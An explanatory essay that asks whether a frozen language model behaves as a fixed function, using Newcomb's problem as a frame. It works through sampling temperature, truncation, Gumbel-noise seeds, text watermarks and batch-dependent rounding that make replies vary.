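# Whether a frozen language model is a fixed function, given sampling randomness and inference nondeterminism

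## What a frozen language model computes, and what Newcomb's problem asks of a predictor

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Companies build chat assistants and software agents on such models, and people describe those agents as making choices, such as accepting an offer or refusing a request. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose), someone has already predicted what an agent will choose. A language model's internal numbers stop changing once training ends, so it seems that anyone with a copy of them could make this kind of prediction about the model. Whether they could depends on what those numbers determine.

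### From a context to a token

Text enters the network as tokens, which are usually fragments of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples, and adds that common words such as "is" often have their own token. The vocabulary is finite and every token has a number, so the network receives a sequence of whole numbers.

That sequence is the context, which is all the text a model is given before it produces its next token. It usually contains more than the user typed. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that developers silently put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. The context also includes whatever the model has already produced in the current reply. A predictor who knows only the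 user's question therefore doesn't know the full input.

The weights are the network's adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities that the network gives with the token that really came next, and nudges every weight to make the right token more probable. Given a set of weights and a context, the network carries out a long chain of arithmetic that ends in one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

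probability of token *i* = exp(logit of *i*) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the context "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words.

| Possible next word | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

So far, the network has computed a list of probabilities without any randomness. Producing a reply also requires a rule for choosing a token from that list. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, here "all". The more common practice is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which would produce "that" about one time in twelve.

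Whichever rule applies, the program adds the chosen token to the end of the context and runs the network again. If the choice was "all", the next pass starts from "So long and thanks for all" and computes new logits. The cycle repeats until the program selects a special stop token or the text reaches a length limit. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, each cycle takes four lines: run the network on the text so far, read off the probabilities for the next position, sample a token, and append it. Only the sampling line involves chance, but it affects every later pass because the appended token becomes part of the input. A different draw at the third token means different logits from the fourth token onwards, and two replies that began alike can argue for opposite things. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

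Theorists define a language model's output in different ways. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the vocabulary and mentions random sampling separately, as a widely used strategy. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines each new token as a function of the preceding tokens, without sampling, so the prompt determines the entire output by definition. Both definitions are reasonable, but a theorem about a network that emits tokens doesn't show whether a deployed system, which usually samples, will give the same output each time it receives the same prompt.

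### What "frozen" means

A model is frozen when its weights no longer change, and it stays frozen during a conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its logits). A model that appears to learn from examples in a prompt is therefore applying the same arithmetic to a longer input.

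Freezing a language model fixes only its weights. An operator can still change the system prompt, switch between greedy decoding and sampling, or alter how the hardware rounds its sums. When sampling, the operator can also change the temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens are drawn, and the seed, which fixes the pseudorandom draws.

Some apparent counterexamples to the claim that a frozen model is a fixed function only reflect different inputs. Suppose two products run the same frozen model, and one recommends taking a single box while the other recommends taking both. If their system prompts differ, the model received two different inputs, and a fixed function may give different outputs for them. The claim is in question only if the answers differ when every token of the context is the same.

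### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the usual version, an agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. By the time the agent chooses, nothing can change the contents.

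| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some of these details were added later. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, and that he gave no figure for the predictor's reliability, saying only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor.

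In every column of the table, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. But most people who take both leave with $1,000, while most who take just one leave with a million. Nozick found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb, with whom Benford had worked, said he would take just one.

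Three decision theories make this split precise. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by the outcome one would expect given that one had performed it. Taking one box is evidence that the box is full, so the theory recommends taking one box when the predictor is accurate enough. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. Taking one box cannot put money into a box that is already closed, so this theory recommends taking both, however accurate the predictor is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory of the same name to replace both. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends the output that would have the best results. An accurate predictor has in effect already computed the same function, much as two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The theory therefore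 treats the prediction as depending on the function's output, and recommends taking one box.

### How good the predictor has to be

"Good enough" has an exact value. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, derives it as follows. Let R be the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given the choice, and let it be the same for people who take one box and people who take both. The expected payoffs, conditional on each act, are then:

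- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. This simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R must exceed 0.5005. At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The threshold is close to one half because the clear box holds so little compared with the opaque box's prize. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55.

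The phrase "given the choice" matters because a predictor can have high overall accuracy without providing an evidential case for one-boxing. Suppose that 95 in every 100 people take both boxes, and a predictor forecasts "both" for everybody. It is right 95% of the time, but it never fills the opaque box, so anyone who takes one box gets nothing. Isaac Levi raised this sort of difficulty in 1975, and Neal deals with it by defining accuracy separately for each choice, as above. If the two accuracies differ, then by the same algebra they must add up to more than 1.001 for the evidential case to hold. This predictor's accuracy is 0 on one-boxers and 1 on two-boxers, which adds up to only 1.

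The literature has no agreed figure for R. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%, and other writers use 90% or 95%. Nozick supposed that everyone would take both boxes at 60%, but Neal thinks plenty of people would still take one. For a language model, the low threshold matters more than this disagreement, because evidential and causal reasoning can conflict even when the predictor is wrong about the model quite often.

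Neal notes that an evidential reasoner should condition on everything she knows as well as on her act, so the threshold applies only if none of her other knowledge bears on whether the prediction is right. He takes an example from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her only whether she was one. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that her opaque box is empty. The oracle's 99% record with contestants in general is therefore the wrong probability for her to use.

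Wolpert and Benford go further and argue that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. On their analysis, the one-boxer assumes that the predictor controls the probability of each forecast given the choice, while the two-boxer assumes that the agent can make the choice statistically independent of the forecast. These assumptions define two incompatible games, and the usual story does not specify which one is being played. Neal replies that the two-boxer's game, so described, leaves out the predictor's skill, which was the point of the problem, and that a forecast can be correlated with a choice without the choice causing it. This reply seems right when the predictor holds a working copy of the agent, since such a predictor plainly has some skill.

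### The inference from fixed weights to a known choice

According to Neal, a predictor of human choices would rely mostly on statistics, sorting people into categories and using the record of each category. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology.

Software looks much easier to predict, because one can copy it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) raises the worry that nobody explains how Newcomb's predictor makes its predictions, then considers AI agents that others can simulate faithfully by running a copy of the underlying computation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) likewise assumes that whoever simulates an agent learns what it will do in the actual game. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) reason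 that source code determines an AI agent's behaviour, so in certain cases one can predict the behaviour reliably by reading the code or running a copy. For language models, Jurafsky and Martin state that greedy decoding always generates exactly the same string given the same model and context.

Written out for a frozen model, the inference goes:

1. The weights no longer change.
2. So the model is a fixed function.
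3. So it has one response to each context.
4. So a predictor holding a copy can know its choice.

Kovařík and colleagues' qualification "in certain cases" matters because an agent may have a source of randomness that the predictor cannot predict. They give the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. A simulator who learns only those probabilities gains no advantage, but one who can also predict the random draw wins every time, even though the robot's program is equally fixed in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a perfect model of a deterministic agent always matches it, while nondeterminism weakens but does not eliminate the connection between prediction and action.

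The weak point is the word "function" in step 2, which could name any of four things:

- **Context to logits:** the network's arithmetic, ending in one raw score per token.
- **Context to probabilities:** the same arithmetic followed by the softmax, at a stated temperature.
- **Context and seed to text:** the whole generation loop, with its pseudorandom draws pinned down.
- **Context, seed, batch and hardware to text:** the loop as a real server runs it, where rounding can depend on which other requests share the pass.

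The two mappings that output text both need more input than the context. The argument that fixed weights give fixed probabilities, and therefore "one response to each context", switches from a function that outputs probabilities to one that outputs text. If the input includes the seed, there is a single response, at least in exact arithmetic, but the predictor then needs the seed as well as a copy of the model. Greedy decoding makes the seed irrelevant, but the batch and the hardware can still affect the arithmetic. On a shared server, even Jurafsky and Martin's guarantee therefore holds only if the copy's arithmetic is close enough to the original's to pick the same tokens.

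## Temperature and seeds: how fixed weights give varying answers

A chat assistant can give two different answers to the same question, usually because the program drew different tokens from the same probabilities. Two settings, the temperature and the seed, control those draws.

### Temperature

The temperature, T, is a number by which the program divides every logit before it applies the softmax:

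probability of token *i* = exp(logit of *i* / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

At T = 1 the division changes nothing. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens, with logits 2 and 1:

| T | exp(2 / T) | exp(1 / T) | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 54.60 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| towards 0 | grows without limit | grows without limit, but far more slowly | 1 |

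With two candidate tokens, the top token's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), where gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. Logits of 12 and 11 would therefore give the same results as any other pair that differ by 1, and halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily.

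Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens by probability. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, but "all" was already the most likely token.

T = 1 is arguably the natural setting, because training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities at T = 1 fit real text, but an operator can choose another. The sampled policy is the probability distribution over responses that the weights and decoding settings together define for each context. Changing the temperature changes the sampled policy while the weights stay frozen.

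### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Because the exponential of any finite number is positive, every token in the vocabulary keeps some probability at any temperature above zero, and so does every string of tokens. Real computers round extremely small numbers to zero, so this holds exactly only in ideal arithmetic. If a prompt offers two choices, a model that samples from the full distribution has some chance of choosing either.

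The chance of drawing a nonsensical token grows with the length of the reply. If such tokens have a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, a reply of 5,000 tokens has a 39% chance of containing at least one. Operators often deal with this by truncation, which removes the unlikely tokens before the draw and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

Top-k truncation keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. With k = 2, the example above keeps "all" and "the", whose probabilities at T = 1 rise to 0.57 and 0.43. Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens, in descending order, until their probabilities add up to p. Google's *Content generation parameters* illustrates this with tokens A, B and C at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If p is 0.5, the program chooses only between A and B. Top-p therefore keeps few tokens when one is much more probable than the rest and many when the probabilities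 are spread out, whereas top-k always keeps the same number.

Truncation can make a rare choice impossible. Suppose a model answers Newcomb's problem with a single token and gives "one" a probability of 0.95 and "both" 0.05. Sampling from the full distribution produces "both" one time in twenty. With top-p set to 0.9, the program never produces it, although the weights are the same. Experimenters who want the whole distribution therefore switch truncation off, as Foster did in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of whether language models can randomise their choices.

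A decoding bug can also change a model's output while its weights stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that systematically blocked the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. The model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code.

### Drawing a token with Gumbel noise

The program still has to turn a list of probabilities into one token. The textbook way is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and go down the list, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. Most modern inference engines, the programs that run models for users, do something else because it is faster on graphics processors. Karvonen and colleagues set out the procedure, which goes by the name of Gumbel-max sampling:

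1. Apply top-k and top-p by setting the logit of every excluded token to minus infinity.
2. For each token, draw a noise value from the Gumbel distribution. One way is to draw a number u evenly from between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln u).
3. Multiply the noise by T and add it to the token's logit.
4. Take the token with the highest total.

This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability at temperature T. With two tokens, the top one loses only if the other token's noise exceeds its own by more than gap / T. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic distribution, so the top token wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), the same expression as before.

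If the logits are again 2 and 1, and the draws of u are 0.3 for the top token and 0.8 for the other, the noise values are −0.19 and 1.50. At T = 1 the totals are 1.81 and 2.50, so the sampler picks the token with the lower logit. At T = 0.5 the same noise is halved, the totals are 1.91 and 1.75, and the sampler picks the top token. At T = 0 the noise has no effect and decoding is greedy.

The numbers u come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a seed into a long sequence of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The context determines the logits and the seed determines the noise, so together they determine the token. The token then joins the context, and the next token follows in the same way. A sampled model is therefore a deterministic function of context and seed, provided that the same context always produces exactly the same logits.

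Karvonen and colleagues used this to let a customer check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. Earlier tests compared the distribution of a provider's replies with that of a trusted copy, but many replies are consistent with one distribution, so a dishonest provider has room to cheat. If both sides use the same seed, there is almost no room left. The checker feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy, adds the noise generated from the seed, and sees which token the copy would have picked at each position. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were typically only two or three alternatives. The test could also detect a provider that used the wrong seed.

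The remaining mismatches came from small numerical differences in the logits. The 98% figure also overstates how closely a copy writing its own reply would match, because the checker compares each token given the provider's preceding text, while the copy would continue from its own first mismatch. If mismatches were independent and occurred at 2% of positions, only 13% of 100-token replies would match in full, so a shared seed would not reliably predict a model's whole reply.

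In principle, an operator could draw all the noise before anyone types a prompt, save it in a file and supply it along with the context. The reply would still be unpredictable if the seed came from an unpredictable physical source, and we can describe any random process as a deterministic one with a random input. But the variation would come from outside the weights, which matters when someone claims that the model itself randomises.

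### The probability of a choice

Newcomb's predictor forecasts a choice, and many different replies can express the same one. Let the choice probability, p, be the probability that a complete sampled response ends in a given choice, such as taking one box. It is a sum:

p = sum, over every complete response that ends in one-boxing, of the probability of that response

For a model that answers with a single token, this is just the probability of the token or tokens that mean "one box". Most current models first write out a chain of reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens, and only then answer. For them it helps to split the sum in two:

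p = sum, over every possible chain of reasoning, of (probability of that reasoning × probability of one-boxing after it)

Suppose that only three chains of reasoning were possible. The first focuses on the predictor's record, has probability 0.5 and leads to one-boxing 98% of the time. The second focuses on the fact that the boxes are already closed, has probability 0.3 and leads to one-boxing 5% of the time. The third favors neither choice, has probability 0.2 and leads to one-boxing 50% of the time. The overall probability of one-boxing is then p = 0.49 + 0.015 + 0.10 = 0.605. Measuring the probability of one-boxing at the final answer token of a single run would give 0.98, 0.05 or 0.5 rather than p. The final answer token can therefore have a high probability even when the two choices were almost equally likely at the start of the reply.

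Nobody can compute the real sum term by term, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 strings of 1,000 tokens. But one can estimate it by running the model many times on the same context and counting how often each answer appears. Foster does this for a simple game in which each player picks one of two letters, starting every decision in a fresh conversation with the settings held constant. He collected 480 replies per decision problem from each model that he ran on his own hardware, and 120 from each commercial model to limit the cost. When the true probability is one half, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with 480 replies and 9 points with 120. Estimating that probability to within one point would take nearly 10,000 runs.

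Those runs must also share one exact context. Foster rotated the letters and the order in which the prompt listed the two actions. In one version of the game, Gemma 4, a model from Google, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies with reasoning on. The estimated probability of choosing a given action was therefore 0 or 1 for each prompt in that set, but pooling the orders gives each action half of the choices, which makes the model appear to choose at random.

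### Greedy decoding and the most probable choice

Setting the temperature to zero does not always produce the answer with the highest total probability. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but most of an answer's probability can come from replies that begin with other tokens.

Suppose a reply to Newcomb's problem can open with one of three tokens. The first has probability 0.4, and every reply that starts with it ends in taking one box. The other two have probability 0.3 each, and every reply that starts with either of them ends in taking both boxes. With the same weights, greedy decoding always produces a one-box reply because it picks the most probable first token, while sampling at T = 1 produces a two-box reply 60% of the time.

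Lowering the temperature gradually shows where the change occurs, if it affects only the opening token:

| T | Probability of taking one box | Probability of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

The majority answer changes at a temperature of about 0.42. Truncation has a similar effect. With top-k at 2, the program keeps the first token and only one of the two tied ones, and one-boxing rises from 40% to 57%.

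The example is invented, and the two rules will agree where one choice dominates every opening. Still, it shows why the common shortcut of running a model once at temperature zero can mislead. That run shows what the greedy version does with that context, which may be the minority choice of the sampled version that the public uses. In this example, someone who used a greedy copy to predict the sampled model would be wrong more often than right.

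### Who sets these controls in 2026

In 2026 the largest American providers took much of this control away from their customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything except the default causes an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 (launched in June), and can cause one on Claude Haiku 5.5 (launched in October). In August Anthropic also removed the three parameters from the standard request methods of its Python library.

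Anthropic doesn't repeat the rule in its launch note for every later model, but its help pages suggest that the rule still applies. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* names six models on which a customer's sampling settings can interfere with the company's text watermark. All six came out before Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so their users cannot choose a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and developers can then leave both parameters in. OpenAI also tells developers to remove the option that returns token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, so an outsider studying such a model cannot read any of the distribution directly and has to estimate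 it by counting replies.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for its Gemini models on July 21, 2026 (Google, 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model accepts requests with a custom temperature but ignores the value. This is riskier for an experimenter than an error message, because someone who sets the temperature to zero gets a normal reply and may report it as greedy decoding when the model used its default settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, creates the same risk for Claude Opus 4.7 by silently dropping the three settings, even though Anthropic's own service would have refused the request.

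Since October 8, the Gemini API has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Google. Code that has requested Gemini 3.5 Flash by name since its release in May now reaches a different model, which ignores the temperature the code sets.

Customers have never had much assurance that fixing the seed will reproduce a response. Google's documentation from before the July change promises only a "best effort" to do so, and says the service picks a random seed for each request if none is fixed. It describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic". The July deprecation list includes temperature, top-p and top-k but not the seed. Neither OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 nor Anthropic's notes on its sampling restrictions mentions seeds.

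People who run a model themselves have full control over its sampling settings. Foster downloaded three open-weight models, whose weights are public, and tested them with reasoning off at temperatures from 0.25 to as high as 2, stopping where too many replies became invalid. For the commercial models, he could only set the temperature to 1 where the provider accepted a value and use the default elsewhere, and the providers don't disclose all their sampling settings. A commercial model's sampled policy therefore depends partly on the company that serves it, which could change how often the model takes one box by changing a default and leaving the weights as they are.

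### Watermarks: draws that depend on a secret

A provider can also replace the source of the random draws, which is how some text watermarks work. These watermarks are statistical patterns that let someone with a secret key estimate whether a particular model wrote a text.

The Gumbel method gives a simple way to build a watermark. Ordinarily the noise for each token comes from a seed unrelated to the text. A watermarking program could instead compute the noise from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It then picks the token with the highest total, as usual. Later, someone with the key can recompute the noise at each position in a text and check whether the tokens there tend to have high noise values, which they would not in text from another source. This check can be done without the model.

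Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its future models would carry a text watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The Gumbel scheme above illustrates the general idea and isn't necessarily Claude's procedure. According to Anthropic, the key and a few preceding words determine which word the model picks, replacing an arbitrary random number generator.

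Anthropic's release notes first list the watermark on September 1, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On November 3 Anthropic added Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but noted that text from Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. By early December its help page listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, six of them with the same caveat.

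A watermark of this kind works only where several next words are acceptable. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has one right continuation, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Code and factual passages therefore carry less of the watermark. In a reply that reasons before it answers, the final token often has a probability close to 1, so the key would have little influence on it. The key has more influence earlier in the reply, at the many points where two phrasings are about equally likely, and the chosen phrasing becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

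Anthropic reports that the watermark has no practical effect on quality or content. It cites internal tests, for which it gives no figures, and a Google DeepMind experiment that watermarked part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings measure average quality over many conversations, so they could stay the same even if the watermark changed a model's choice in one particular context.

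If the watermark key and the preceding tokens fixed every draw, there would be no separate seed for each request, and the same prompt would produce the same reply every time, apart from numerical differences. The model would still appear to vary, because different prompts would lead to different draws. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's watermark works this way. It compares the method to a board game in which the players use the digits of pi instead of dice rolls, starting from a randomly chosen digit. If Claude's procedure has a similar random start, two identical requests can still get different answers, and the key alone would not be enough to predict them.

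## Batch-dependent arithmetic: why greedy decoding may not repeat

Even with greedy decoding, a model on a shared server can give two different replies to the same prompt. The server rounds as it adds numbers, so the result can vary with the order of the additions, which depends on how many other requests it is handling at that moment. The differences are tiny, and most don't change the text. Occasionally one changes a token, which then affects the rest of the reply.

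### Addition that depends on its order

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) illustrates this with three-digit decimals. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,250 when only three digits are kept.

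Because every addition rounds its result, the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1,000, the second gives 8, and their total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The true total is 1,012, and both orders are legitimate ways to do the sum.

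Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true total is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up each time. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

### How other people's requests change the order

Producing one token takes one pass through the network, and much of that pass consists of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) has many small processors that work in parallel, so the routine that computes a sum has to divide the additions among them. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors that must add up four numbers for each request. If there is one request, the routine gives each processor two numbers, so that neither sits idle, and then adds the two partial sums. If there are four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add each request's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the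 same request would get 1,010 when the server is quiet and 1,000 when it is busy.

A batch is the set of requests that a server processes together in one pass. Batching is much faster than handling requests one at a time, and servers let requests join and leave between tokens. The batch for a user's 50th token may therefore differ from the batch for the 49th. Each batch depends on how many other people are using the service, how long their prompts are and how far along their replies are.

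Other requests can also affect where the server splits a long prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on the inference engine SGLang, gives the example of a server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at once and receives two prompts of 6,000 tokens each. The first pass takes all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt had been longer, the split in the second would have come earlier, and the routine could have grouped the second prompt's sums differently. Servers also store intermediate results for text they have recently processed, and reusing those results can change how the sums are grouped.

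In exact arithmetic, batching would not affect the output, because the network computes each request's numbers independently. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that even on real hardware, the words in other people's requests have no influence. Only the size and shape of the batch matter, because they determine the order of the additions.

A routine is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on the batch, and most of the fast routines are not. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone by the same second matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, where each entry was a sum of 4,096 terms as large as about a million.

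### Why thread timing is not the cause

People often attribute the variation to timing instead. A GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order, and if each one added its result to a running total on finishing, the order of the additions would vary from run to run. Some operations, called atomic adds, do work this way.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because a language model's forward pass, which computes logits from the context, usually contains no atomic adds. Its routines combine partial sums in a set order, regardless of which processor finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. The forward pass repeats exactly if the whole batch is the same.

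In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide independent evidence for this. They ran each test text alone twice before running it in a batch. No top token changed between the two solo runs in any valid test, so the changes they found later came from batching.

This matters for prediction because an operator could in principle record every batch and run it again, whereas nobody could log and replay the exact timing of thousands of threads. Thinking Machines Lab describes the server as deterministic given all the requests it is processing. A single user sees variation only because the output also depends on other people's requests, which are not part of that user's input. The lab says the same problem arises on ordinary processors and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

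### From a shifted logit to a different reply

The top-two gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest logit at one step. A token flip is a change in the top token caused only by rounding differences. Suppose the top two logits are 12.03 and 12.00. If a different order of additions lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the second token leads by 0.01 and greedy decoding picks it. In general, if rounding differences change each logit by at most some amount, a flip can occur only when the gap is at most twice that amount.

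Once two runs produce different tokens, they continue from different contexts. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, first one at a time and then in changing batches, with 512 tokens per reply. In the 80 replies they plotted, the two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. After the first difference, most replies differed again almost immediately.

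Rounding errors do not build up as a reply gets longer. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the intermediate numbers that the model stores for each token with those from a reference run. The distance between them stayed small and steady until the first flip, when it jumped by a factor of about 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. Long replies are at greater risk because they contain more tokens that could flip.

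Batching also affects sampled replies. With a fixed seed, it can change which token is chosen when the two highest totals of logit and noise nearly tie. Without a fixed seed, the draw is already random, and rounding only changes the odds slightly. In the number format that deployed models commonly use, a typical logit shift is about 0.08, which would turn an even chance between two tokens into 52 to 48.

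### A thousand greedy runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab tested greedy decoding on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with reasoning off, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, where they began to name his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged later, since no completion appeared more than 78 times. When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 completions were identical.

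If no completion makes up more than 7.8% of the runs, two runs drawn at random match in full less than 8% of the time. So a greedy copy of this model, run under similar conditions, would nearly always get some of the model's exact text wrong. The first split didn't matter to the meaning, though, because Queens is part of New York City. A biography can also continue in many acceptable ways, so 80 completions from one such prompt are weak evidence of how much a short answer or a decision would vary.

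### How often a token flips

In a November 2026 preprint, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured flips one token at a time. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, using 16-bit numbers (float16). They recorded the highest logits at every position, then ran the same texts in batches of 32 and checked whether the top token had changed.

| Top-two gap | Steps | Flips |
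|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,821 | 0 |
| 0.5 and above | 22,256 | 0 |

That makes 62 flips in 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Every flip occurred where the gap was below 0.05. With only two tokens to choose from, a gap that small means probabilities no further apart than about 51% and 49% at temperature 1. Fewer than 5% of these near-ties flipped.

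The 0.05 limit holds only for this test, because the size of the rounding error depends on the number format. In a separate comparison of three formats with the same model and the same number of steps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got these results:

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Typical shift in the top-two gap | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.011 | 45 |
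| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.084 | 320 |

Bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 is less precise because it has three fewer fraction bits. Its smallest steps should therefore be 2³ = 8 times as large as float16's, and the smallest measured shift was exactly 8 times as large.

Deployed models commonly run in bfloat16, where flips can happen at wider gaps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned version of the same small model answer school maths problems in bfloat16. Half of the flips came at gaps of 0.125 or less, but some came at gaps as wide as 0.5, where a sampler choosing between two tokens at temperature 1 would pick the more likely one 62% of the time. In another version of the model, one flip came at a gap of 0.875, where the sampler would pick the more likely token 71% of the time.

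Chu and colleagues measured five larger models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on maths and programming tasks in bfloat16. They counted steps only up to the first difference in each reply, because after that the two runs are continuing different text. The chosen token flipped at between 0.3% and 1.3% of those steps. In four of the models, the token from the reference run was always among the top three in the batched run, as expected if flips happen when the top tokens are nearly tied.

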